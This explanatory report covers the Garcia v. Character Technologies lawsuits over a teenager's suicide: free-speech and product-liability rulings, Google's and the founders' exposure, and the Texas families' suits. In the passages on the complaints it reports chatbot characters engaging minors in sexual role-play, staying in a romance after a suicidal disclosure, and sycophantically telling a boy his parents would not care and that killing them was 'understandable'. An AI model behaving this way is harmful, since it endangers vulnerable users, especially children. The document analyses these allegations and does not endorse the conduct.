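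Users can be speakers too. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about trees or a polite note to a noisy neighbour is using it to express something. EFF and CDT say users can also direct a chatbot without realising it. They cite a 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot astonished Roose, who later broke the story of Setzer's death, by talking of secret, destructive desires. They say it was only following his prompts.

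By this reasoning, Setzer co-wrote his conversations with Daenerys. In one sense he did, since he wrote his own side and probably edited some of the replies. But the lawyers' tests had shown that a user's share of the words can be tiny. Even if Setzer helped write a love story, that would not settle whether the company was careless in supplying the rest.

### Listeners' rights and the risk of bland answers

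Character.AI's own argument about listeners' rights avoids most of this trouble over authorship. The Supreme Court has said several times that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), which EFF and CDT cite, the Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad, whatever rights the foreign senders had. People had written that propaganda, so to win on this ground, Character.AI would have needed a court to extend the principle to text that perhaps nobody had written.

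One argument for protecting chatbot output as speech is practical. FIRE asks whether, without that protection, the government could forbid AI systems to criticise officials or make them leave black airmen and women soldiers out of military history. Branum worries about a law requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders. Damages could restrict speech less directly. A developer that feared a lawsuit over any upsetting reply might limit its model to answers suitable for its most sensitive users, and a person who wanted a frank conversation about grief or depression would then get a refusal or a helpline number.

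Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Bloomberg Government that a jury should not be able to decide that *Romeo and Juliet* was unreasonable in portraying teenage suicide romantically. He added that most great literature is emotionally manipulative and that only a tiny fraction of any audience acts on it.

The comparison is less convincing for a chatbot than for a play. Shakespeare could not know who would be in his audience, but the Daenerys character was answering one boy who had already told it that he was thinking of suicide. The television and music cases are limited as precedents for the same reason, since every viewer saw the same programme and every buyer heard the same song. A developer can train its model to respond differently to a user who says he wants to die, which a record company cannot do with a song.

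Bergman finds it repugnant that a minor could have a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". His objection has force, but the user's age alone does not decide the issue, because in Brown the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to children.

Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, suggests a better answer. She argues that even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect it, and she notes that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A court that took this approach could protect chatbots' political opinions and still allow a suit over a chatbot that encouraged a child to commit suicide. It would avoid the danger that FIRE and Branum describe, which comes from treating no AI output as speech.

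Her approach would not guarantee that families win. AEI thinks they would have to meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement, which requires that the speaker's words be directed to producing imminent lawless action and be likely to produce it. A language model has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so its words may not be "directed" to anything. If courts applied the test literally, a chatbot company could be safer from liability than a person who typed the same message. Courts would probably have to adapt the test, perhaps by asking what the company knew about its product's replies.

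### Design and content

Garcia also blamed the app's design, including its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms. This argument did not depend on whether the output was speech. If the design caused the injury, damages would penalise careless engineering without restricting the ideas the characters could express.

FIRE's reply relies on Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard, an April 2025 decision by a federal court in Illinois in a case against video game companies. The plaintiffs said that the companies could have fixed the harmful features without changing any content. The judge was not persuaded and compared requiring such fixes to banning authors from ending chapters on cliffhangers. A ban would only move the chapter breaks, but it would still regulate how authors tell a story.

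That reply works better for some features than for others. An age check conveys no message, and a company can add one without changing any dialogue. A character's "uhm" is closer to a cliffhanger, because it is part of how the character talks. The sexual role-play and the encouragement of suicide are plainly content, and Garcia could hardly describe their harm without referring to what the words meant. Conway drew a similar line on product liability, allowing those claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions within it.

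## The May 2025 ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product

Character.AI's other main argument for dismissal was that its app was a service. Strict liability applies only to products, so if Conway had agreed, Garcia would have lost her strict liability claims and had to prove that the company was careless. Conway instead treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

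### Products and ideas

Courts developed strict liability with factory goods in mind. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), a California case about a power tool, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from defective products because the injured people were "powerless to protect themselves". SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* says the rule was also meant to push manufacturers to anticipate dangers and design safer goods.

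Florida's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1976, following the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. As Conway noted in her order for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, that text gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but never defines the term. A later edition defines products as tangible goods but also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. In new kinds of cases, Florida courts consider whether strict liability would serve its purpose and what other states have done. They had already extended strict liability to companies that rent out goods.

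Courts had less reason to extend strict liability to ideas. A publisher may be strictly liable if a loose staple in a cookbook cuts a reader's thumb, but it usually isn't if a wrong recipe makes the reader ill. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges worried that people would be afraid to share what they knew if they had to pay for every mistake, however careful they had been.

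Courts have treated entertainment the same way. Conway cited Wilson v. Midway Games (2002), in which a mother alleged that Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son. The judge held that the game was not a product for the purposes of her claim, because the harm came from its expressive ideas. In another case that year, James v. Meow Media, an appeals court separated the "tangible containers" of ideas from what they communicate, so a video cassette can be a product even though the film on it is not.

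### Conway's decision

An app has no physical form, and Character.AI relied on the prevailing theory, as summarised by McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), that software is not a product. But by 2025 courts had split over whether social media platforms were products. A California state judge had found Facebook more like a service, without considering whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. A federal judge in the same state, hearing claims that social media had addicted children, had considered each alleged defect separately and found that faults in how a platform works can resemble faults in a physical object.

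Conway relied most on Brookes v. Lyft (2022), a Florida case. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it conveyed. Conway also cited a 2024 case against the dating app Grindr, in which a plaintiff objected that the app lacked age checks and displayed the nearest users first.

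Neither case is strong authority. The Lyft ruling came from a state trial court. The Grindr opinion was only a recommendation to the judge, and the parties ended the case before she adopted it, as Conway acknowledged in a footnote. The Lyft case was also easier, because a screen can distract a driver whatever it shows, whereas Setzer's alleged injury came through what the characters wrote to him.

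Conway accepted that the conversations may have been what finally harmed him, but reasoned that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken alone, that reasoning would also cover Mortal Kombat, whose violence was possible only because somebody had designed the game, yet the mother in that case lost. Conway's conclusion was narrower, because she called the app a product only "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in it.

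Some readers took the ruling to decide more than it did. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project announced that Conway had reached the core issue of whether the language model behind the app was a defective product, but she had written about the app, not the model, and had not found anything defective. A Morrison Foerster note was titled *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one trial judge's preliminary ruling. The product-or-service question was still in dispute after the settlement, according to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026).

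### Sorting the allegations

Conway gave the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as examples of allegations about content. Her examples of allegations about design were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to filter out indecent material.

Some features are easy to classify under Conway's test. A missing age check or report button is a design flaw because it is the same flaw whatever the characters discuss. The typing dots are also part of the design. The Daenerys character's last answer to Setzer consists entirely of words, so a product claim based only on its wording would fail the test.

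Many of the allegations involve both the app's design and what its characters say. Conway treated human mannerisms as design, though some of them, such as "uhm", are also dialogue. A filter for indecent material is software, but a jury can't decide whether it is defective without deciding which material was indecent. The missing crisis notices are a little easier to classify, since they depend on what the user writes rather than on what the character says in response.

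The therapist characters are hard to classify as either content or design. When a user creates a character and labels it "Psychologist", that label is the user's content. The company's software recommends the character to other people, which looks more like design. What the character tells them about their anxiety is content, although the company's model generates it.

After the ruling, Garcia described the design more broadly in her September 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*), naming the characters' human mannerisms, long memory, constant mirroring of users' emotions and possessiveness. Memory is plainly engineering, but possessiveness is harder to classify because it consists of things the characters say. The Daenerys character, for example, once asked Setzer to ignore other women's romantic interest in him, a line that could appear in a romance novel.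 Such lines would look much more like a design choice if the company had trained its model to produce them because they kept lonely users on the app. Garcia would have needed internal documents to show that, and discovery was due to run until May 2026.

### What happened to each claim

Conway dismissed one claim against Character.AI, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to rewrite it. All the others survived.

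| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Continued | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Continued | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence per se | Continued | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats simulated sexual activity |
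| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Continued | Characters insisted they were real, and Garcia alleged that her son believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | It was too early to say whether use of the app was adequate payment for his data |
| Wrongful death | Continued | Conway did not discuss it separately; it depends on the other claims |
| Emotional distress | Dismissed | No physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia or in her presence |

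On negligence, the company argued that it had no duty to prevent Setzer's suicide. Florida law normally imposes such a duty only on someone who has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient, and Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty under McCain v. Florida Power (1992), which requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others to take reasonable care to reduce it. She had limited the product claims to design but did not limit this duty in the same way, so ordinary negligence may have been Garcia's broadest basis for damages. The company could still raise a free-speech defence to the negligence claim later.

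The deceptive practices claim survived in a reduced form. Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son thought the therapist characters were licensed. Conway let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that he thought the characters were real people. His answer to his mother about the "AI bot" would have made that difficult to prove.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticised several of these rulings in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog. He argues that a character's claim to be human is part of the fiction, not marketing. He also asks how a warning would have reached Garcia when her son used the app. A notice to parents or a clearer label in the app store might have reached her, but she would have had to show that she would have seen it.

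Goldman's objection to the unjust enrichment ruling is his most persuasive. The claim requires the defendant to have kept a benefit unfairly, and Conway was not ready to say that Setzer had received enough in return for his subscription fees and data. Goldman replies that courts don't normally ask whether a bargain was good, and that almost every online business keeps its customers' data and uses it to win repeat business. But Garcia had an advantage over an ordinary dissatisfied customer, because her son was a minor and she had disavowed any contract he had made with the company.

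The emotional distress claim failed because the conduct was not outrageous enough to meet a demanding standard. Conway had held in an earlier case that conduct meeting that standard typically involves offensive physical contact, which a chatbot cannot make. The claim would also have failed because the conduct was directed at Setzer and his mother did not witness it.

### Why Section 230 played no part

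The judge's 49-page ruling does not mention Section 230, although Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reported that she had rejected a claim of immunity under it. According to Bloomberg Government, no defendant in any of the chatbot cases had invoked the statute as of October 2025.

We can only infer why Character.AI did not raise Section 230, the internet industry's favourite defence. To use it, the company would have had to argue that somebody else had written the characters' replies, whereas its free-speech argument did not require it to name any author. Goldman thinks this also left the company free to deny being a publisher in other kinds of case, such as defamation. It may also have been reluctant to invite the first ruling that Section 230 does not cover a chatbot, especially in a case about a dead child. It lost little by waiting, since a defendant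 can raise the statute later in a lawsuit.

Character.AI could have argued that Section 230 protected it. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that favours extending Section 230 to generative AI, points to Dyroff v. Ultimate Software (2019). In that case, a federal appeals court protected a website even though its software recommended groups and sent notifications, because these tools treated all content alike. Character.AI could have said that another user created the Daenerys chatbot, that Setzer wrote his own side of the romantic conversation, and that the model continued their text by the same method it used for everyone.

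The immunity argument would have worked best for material that users wrote, such as a character's name, description and greeting. It is much weaker for the chatbot's replies, because Character.AI's model composed new sentences, whereas the software in Dyroff passed on posts that people had written. According to the Daily Journal, no court had explicitly extended the immunity to AI output.

Section 230 does not always protect a company that recommends other people's posts. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts two decisions. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court let some claims proceed because TikTok's algorithm had allegedly recommended harmful videos to a child, and the resulting feed could count as the company's own creation. A year later, a New York court took the opposite view of Meta's algorithms. Under the TikTok court's reasoning, the more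 firmly a chatbot company claims the chatbot's words as its own speech under the First Amendment, the harder it becomes to attribute them to somebody else under Section 230.

Garcia's focus on design also made the Section 230 defence less useful. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that Section 230 often does not bar claims about a system's design or safety features, even where a third party's content contributed to the harm. The firm cites Lemmon v. Snap (2021), in which parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed.

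Jonathan Blavin, the Character.AI lawyer whose motion to dismiss was quoted by Courthouse News, has since co-written an article on Section 230. According to his firm's summary, *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026), the article concludes that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case if the plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content.

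### Whether a model's design can be separated from its words

Goldman calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in an app "illusory", because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He had already made this objection to the social media rulings, but it applies with more force to a language model. A film company can replace a faulty cassette without changing the script, but a model has no separate script. The same learned numbers that make a character grammatical also make it affectionate, hesitant or possessive. To make the character less possessive, an engineer has to make possessive sentences less probable, which changes what the character says. If this is right, a jury that penalises the model's design also penalises its speech.

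Goldman also argued that design choices are a developer's expression, and that the First Amendment categorically prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court contradicted that second argument a month later in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (June 2025), when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The decision does not establish that a role-play app must do the same, but it does show that the Constitution allows some age-check requirements.

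Much of what Garcia complained about, such as the lack of age checks, parental controls and a report button, lies outside the model, so Goldman's objection leaves those claims largely intact.

The March 2025 brief quoted by Law360 offers a reply for the model itself, because it placed the fault in the decision to design such a chatbot at all. The question then becomes what text the company used for training, what dangers it tested for, and what it did about the results, all before Setzer opened the app. The chat logs would then be evidence of a defect.

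Courts have also treated information as a product when people use it as a tool. In the mushroom case, the judges distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass. A chart that leaves out a mountain is defective, even though the defect is missing information.

But a love story, unlike a chart, can't be checked against the facts, so a jury that called one defective would to some extent be judging its content. Garcia's claim required the least judgment of content where she objected that the software stayed in role after a child told it he was thinking of suicide. A developer could decide that a character should stop at that point whatever the story was about. She would have had much more trouble challenging the months of romance that came before, because the alleged defect there was the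 text of the story itself.

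## Why Google was a defendant

Google never owned Character.AI or ran its app. Garcia sued Google because, she alleged, the app's technology came from Google and ran on Google's computers. She also sued because Google later paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology and hire back the people who had built it. In May 2025 Conway let almost all of the claims against Google continue. It was less certain that the claims against the two founders would continue, because neither man had an obvious connection with Florida.

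### From LaMDA to Character.AI

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000, and his work there included the search engine's spell checker, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. In 2017 he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Daniel De Freitas led Google's work on two experimental chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Google trained LaMDA on dialogue and stories so that it could hold open-ended conversations.

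According to Garcia's account, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), the two men asked to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Fortune (2025) also reported that Google had refused to release a chatbot the pair had developed, and that a lawyer for Garcia called it the "precursor" of Character.AI.

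Some of Google's researchers had warned that people read too much meaning into a language model's fluent text. One of them, Timnit Gebru, co-led a Google team on AI ethics until December 2020. In a sworn statement that Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Gebru quoted a paper she had written with seven co-authors in 2020. The paper called work on imitating human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". She said Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper.

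In an interview quoted by The Verge Today's *Character ai google wrongful death lawsuit* (2024), Shazeer said he left Google because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". In August 2025 his lawyers told the court that safety concerns and Google's policies had nothing to do with his decision. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a company worried about its brand is usually worried about what its chatbot might say.

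Garcia and Shazeer also disagreed about what the founders took with them. She alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". He swore that his new company had built its own model, drawing on research he had published while at Google but using none of Google's private code, data or trade secrets.

### The cloud contract of May 2023

Training and running a large language model takes a great deal of computing power. Until March 2023 Character.AI rented most of its computers from Microsoft and Oracle, according to Shazeer's declaration, which Garcia also gave the Senate. In May 2023 the company signed a contract with Google Cloud, after considering another supplier.

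Google provided specialised chips and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without those chips. But by then the website had been open to the public for about eight months, running mostly on other companies' machines.

Setzer opened his account in April, the month before the cloud contract, and died in February 2024. The contract was the only one of the two companies' main dealings that overlapped with his use of the app. The founders' work at Google came before he opened his account, and the $2.7 billion deal came after his death.

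### The $2.7 billion deal

Character.AI announced the deal on 2 August 2024, which makes August a better date for the founders' departure than the September date Harrison Dupré gave two years later. One passage in Shazeer's motion to dismiss also gives September, but it cites his sworn declaration, which gives August.

Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model, which left Character.AI free to license it to others. At a hearing in April 2025, the defendants said that only Google had a licence. Google also hired both founders and about 30 of their researchers, roughly a fifth of the staff. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the previous funding round. TechYes found this odd because Google was paying investors for the value of their shares without technically acquiring any.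 Part of the explanation is in Shazeer's declaration, which says that Character.AI itself bought back all its outstanding shares, including his.

The deal's legal consequences differed considerably from those of an ordinary purchase. If Google had merged with Character Technologies, it would normally have inherited the company's liabilities, including any claim by Setzer's family. If it had bought all the shares, Character Technologies would have remained liable as a Google subsidiary. A company that buys only another's assets usually doesn't take on its liabilities, although courts make exceptions when the buyer continues the same business.

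Character.AI kept its app, users and legal liabilities when Google hired its founders and licensed its technology. A deal like that doesn't make Google responsible for harm Character.AI had already caused. To win against Google, Garcia had to show that Google itself had done something wrong before her son died.

She alleged that the deal had left behind "a shell of a company". Character.AI planned to stop developing its own models and use freely available ones, such as Meta's Llama. Shazeer swore that, as he understood it, the company still had enough money for several years. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a little over two years later.

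Licence-and-hire deals also raise a competition question, because companies must normally notify the US antitrust authorities before a large acquisition but may not have to before taking a non-exclusive licence and hiring some staff. In September 2025, the family's lawyers told the court, citing press reports, that the Justice Department was investigating the deal. That inquiry concerned competition, not the app's safety.

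Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model, but stayed less than two years. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* dates the announcement to a Wednesday, which was 17 June, while Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduces his post with the date 18 June. Time zones could explain the difference. Quartz (2026) wrote that he had already left, but The Standard said the timing of his departure was unclear. By October he was working at OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré.

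### Google as the maker of a component

A company that supplies a component of a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes. Under Florida law, this can happen if the component itself is defective, like a tyre that bursts, or if the supplier plays a substantial role in integrating the component into the product's design and the combination is dangerous.

Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google-owned part in the app. Conway agreed that the app's use of similar technology, which Google had made public, would not be enough. She cited Levine v. Wyeth (2010), which held that makers of a brand-name drug had not "supplied" a component to a generic manufacturer merely because it copied their label.

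But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that building and maintaining the app required Google's cloud service. Conway found these allegations enough to support the claim that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The alleged defect was the language model's human-like manner, which led Setzer to read too much into its words.

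The cloud service was the weaker half of this argument. Conway contrasted Google with a manufacturer that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not participated enough in the design of the car to be liable. A supplier of rented computers would seem to have even less say over how a chatbot talks. Garcia therefore had to show that something Google owned had gone into the model.

If Shazeer's declaration was true, nothing had, and her claim would have rested only on the published research that Conway had already ruled out. He was not a neutral witness, because he was a defendant and a Google vice president when he signed it. The family's lawyers replied that his employment contract had restricted what he could do after leaving Google. They described what he had admitted doing soon after he left, but the details are redacted in the public copy of their filing. A comparison of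 the two companies' code and records would have been better evidence than either side's account.

In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component maker for the digital infrastructure behind the app. Google's liability was only a possibility at that stage, since Conway had assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. Google's spokesman José Castañeda replied that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

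### Aiding and abetting

Garcia also alleged that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI to do wrong. She had to show that Character.AI had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial help. Showing that Google was reckless about the danger would not be enough. She did not have to show that the app contained any Google technology.

Google denied that it knew of Character.AI's alleged misconduct or helped with it. It also argued that nobody can aid and abet in a strict liability case, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing of the defect. Judge Conway rejected this argument in a footnote, reasoning that a helper can know that a manufacturer is distributing a defective product, even if the manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter.

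On the question of Google's knowledge, Conway relied on the allegations about LaMDA. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its language models, and Garcia claimed that the founders had built Character.AI on LaMDA. If this was true, Conway reasoned, one could plausibly infer that Google knew the new product was defective. She compared the case with Perlman v. Wells Fargo (2014), in which a bank's fraud investigator had looked into the accounts of a customer who was running a Ponzi scheme and noticed unusual activity.

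That comparison makes Garcia's case look stronger than it was, because the bank's investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts, whereas Google's researchers had examined Google's models before Character.AI had released anything. The law professor adds on Eric Goldman's blog that Conway could not yet consider any corrective measures that Google or Character.AI had taken since 2021. If Google believed those measures had fixed the problem, it lacked the actual knowledge the claim required. Still, Google knew the founders and their ideas better than almost any other supplier could have, and its cautious refusal to release LaMDA had become evidence against it.

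On whether it had helped Character.AI, Google compared its cloud service to any other routine business service. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), where Twitter had offered the terrorist group ISIS the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished Google's service because Garcia alleged that only sophisticated customers could get it and that Google had tailored it to Character.AI's needs. She also noted the alleged length of Google's help and the close relationship between the companies.

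Many AI companies rent tailored computing from a larger company, so the ruling mattered beyond this case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, saw it as a way to sue technology giants that provide money and infrastructure for their partners' harmful products. Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025) quotes the project's director, Meetali Jain, as saying that big companies were boosting startups "not under the brand name of the large company, but with their support". The actual-knowledge requirement would protect most suppliers. But if general awareness that chatbots can mislead people counted as knowledge, almost every large cloud company would have that knowledge.

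Garcia filed another version of her complaint on 1 July 2025, with more detail on the aiding-and-abetting claim, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). It added Setzer's father as a plaintiff.

### Shared responsibility and Google's profits

Garcia also alleged more broadly that all the defendants had worked together to design and market the app. Five of her eight claims against Google treated the defendants as one group, and Google objected that it could not tell from them what it was accused of doing. Conway conceded that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought it gave each defendant fair notice.

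For some claims, the judge did not explain how Google could share responsibility. On negligence, she wrote that the "Defendants, by releasing Character A.I. to the public", had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. But Character.AI had released the app, and Google had declined to release the app's predecessor. She also let the failure-to-warn and deceptive practices claims proceed against Google without separately discussing what it should have told users or what it had told them. Google would have had good reason to raise these points again at summary judgment.

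Conway treated Google separately on unjust enrichment, the claim that it had unfairly kept something of value from Setzer. She ruled that an indirect benefit, such as access to models trained on users' chats, was not enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had direct access to user data, including her son's. Conway let that part of the claim continue but warned that discovery might disprove the allegation. She dismissed Alphabet, Google's parent company, because Garcia had agreed to drop it.

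Google argued throughout that the companies were separate. In a court filing quoted by Insurance Journal, it said its alleged roles as investor, cloud supplier and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm. Castañeda added that Google had never designed or managed Character.AI's models and had not used them in its own products. If so, seven months after the deal, Google was not using the technology it had paid to license in its products. That fits the common view that Google mainly wanted Character.AI's staff. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the deal as Google paying more than $2 billion to "acqui-hire" Shazeer and part of his team.

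Garcia's lawyers argued that Shazeer and Google had used the startup to get around Google's safeguards and expose the public to the technology's risks, while keeping open the option of bringing the technology back to Google. This addressed a weakness in their case, because if the founders had simply left to escape Google's caution, Google would look more like an obstacle than a partner. But Shazeer swore that he had not considered returning to Google until about November 2023, and that he had also talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI about a job. The public parts of the lawyers' September 2025 filing rely mostly on the order of events, which fits either a plan or an employee who left and later changed his mind.

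### The founders and the Florida court

Garcia sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally, alleging that they had designed much of the software and directed Character.AI's conduct. To decide such a claim, a court needs personal jurisdiction, which usually requires the defendant to have enough connection with the state where the court sits. Character.AI offered its app to Floridians and did not contest jurisdiction, but Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida.

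Garcia did not dispute this but argued that the company was the founders' "alter ego", so its connections with Florida counted as theirs. Courts are reluctant to accept this argument because a main purpose of a company is to keep its debts separate from its owners'. She had to show that the founders had dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they had used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse had caused the injury.

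Conway pointed out that the amended complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but she thought some of its allegations could conceivably support the theory. She denied the founders' motions for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the point. Shazeer renewed his motion on 19 August 2025, by which time his lawyers had handed over about 430 documents.

His declaration describes a fairly ordinary startup, with a board that met and kept records, outside accountants, about 150 employees by the time he left, and about $193 million from investors. Miller (2025) reports in *Character.AI cofounders fight 'alter-ego' theory in US lawsuit over teen's suicide* that both founders relied on such evidence. The family's lawyers answered that Shazeer had been chief executive, chairman, sole director and majority shareholder.

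The two descriptions may refer to different periods. Shazeer swore that he became a minority shareholder when a funding round closed in about March 2023, and that a partner from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz joined the board soon afterwards. Setzer started using the app in April 2023. If those dates are right, Shazeer no longer owned most of the company while Setzer was using the app, although he could still have controlled it in practice.

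The improper purpose was probably harder to prove. Garcia's lawyers pointed to the alleged plan to evade Google's safety rules. Shazeer replied that even if he had founded the company for that reason, doing so was not a misuse of the corporate form, a term that normally refers to something like a sham company or a fraud on creditors. Shazeer had the stronger argument, because Google's internal policies were not laws and people are generally free to leave an employer whose rules they dislike.

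Garcia's lawyers also argued, independently of the alter ego theory, that Shazeer could be sued in Florida because he had personally directed a harmful product at the state. They relied on Calder v. Jones (1984), in which the Supreme Court let an actress sue two Florida journalists in California, where she lived, because they had aimed their article at her and that state. But Shazeer's app was available nationwide, and offering a product everywhere is not obviously the same as aiming it at Florida.

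Two families sued Google and the founders in Texas in December 2024, in *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The founders also argued that they had no ties to Texas, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025). Winning on this ground would not have cleared them of wrongdoing, and the families might still have sued them in a state where the founders lived.

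Capriel (2025) reported in *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* that Garcia was still arguing the point in Florida in early December 2025. The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows no ruling on it before news of the settlement a month later.

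## The other four lawsuits, December 2024 to September 2025

Five more families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, in four suits that the defendants later settled alongside Garcia's. Two families sued jointly in Texas in December 2024, and three others filed separately in Colorado and New York in September 2025. The Seattle firm that represented Garcia worked on all four suits. None of the suits led to a ruling on whether the app had harmed a child. The longest dispute, in Texas, was over whether the families could bring their claims in court.

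### The Texas families

The two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, in Marshall (case 2:24-cv-01014). Their complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), identifies them only by initials. A.F.'s son, J.F., was 17 and had autism, and A.R.'s daughter, B.R., was 11. The lawyers seem to have adapted Garcia's papers in a hurry, because the front page has the number of her Florida case and some counts include requests for wrongful death damages, although both children were alive.

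J.F. was 15 and home-schooled when he began using Character.AI in 2023. His parents allowed no social media, restricted his screen time and had set his phone to block any app that Apple rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+ until July 2024, so he could install it without asking them. Within months, A.F. alleges, he almost stopped talking, lost 20 pounds, had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house and began to hurt himself. He also became violent, and when she took his phone in late October 2023, he punched, kicked and bit her. A psychologist and other therapists could not explain the change. About a week later, she took the phone again while he slept and found a message in which he tried to persuade a younger sibling to download Character.AI.

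The complaint reproduces messages from several characters. One told J.F. that it had hurt itself when it was sad. When he planned to show his injuries to his parents, the replies convinced him that his parents would not care. A character presented as a psychologist suggested that his parents had stolen his childhood, and one named "Your mom and sister" continued a sexual advance after he objected. The replies were inconsistent, as they had been with Setzer, and one character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested that he call a hotline.

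The lawyers word their most startling allegation, about violence against J.F.'s parents, in more than one way. In a heading in the complaint, they accuse the app of encouraging him to murder them. In the text below it, they allege that a character suggested that killing them was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had called it an "understandable" response. Calling a killing understandable is different from telling someone to commit it, and the difference would matter to a court applying the Supreme Court's incitement test. The nearest thing to a call for action came from a character modelled on a celebrity, which called J.F. a spoiled kid and urged him to "do something" about his parents.

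The lawyers blame much of this on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. People tend to prefer replies that take their side, so training a model on their ratings makes it more likely to agree. When J.F. wrote that his parents were somewhat overprotective, a character answered that they were far too protective and would not let him grow up. A school friend might have said the same, but J.F. could hear it from one character after another, none of which had met his parents. The allegation suits a design claim fairly well because it concerns a tendency that many characters shared rather than the wording of any one reply.

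B.R.'s case takes up about one page of the 126-page complaint. A.R. alleges that her daughter, B.R., was nine when an older pupil showed her the app, and that B.R. used it for almost two years before A.R. found out in October 2024. She also alleges that sexual conversations on the app led B.R. to develop sexualised behaviour too early. The complaint quotes none of those conversations, as Character.AI pointed out in a motion that A.F. attached to her testimony.

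The dates are also uncertain. Character.AI found an account that B.R. had created on 19 August 2024, only about two months before her mother's discovery. The company had not released a phone app until May 2023. It acknowledged that earlier use of the website or another account could explain the gap. It dated J.F.'s account to 1 July 2023, but his mother says he started around April. The later date still roughly fits her version of events, since his home-schooling went well until about that summer.

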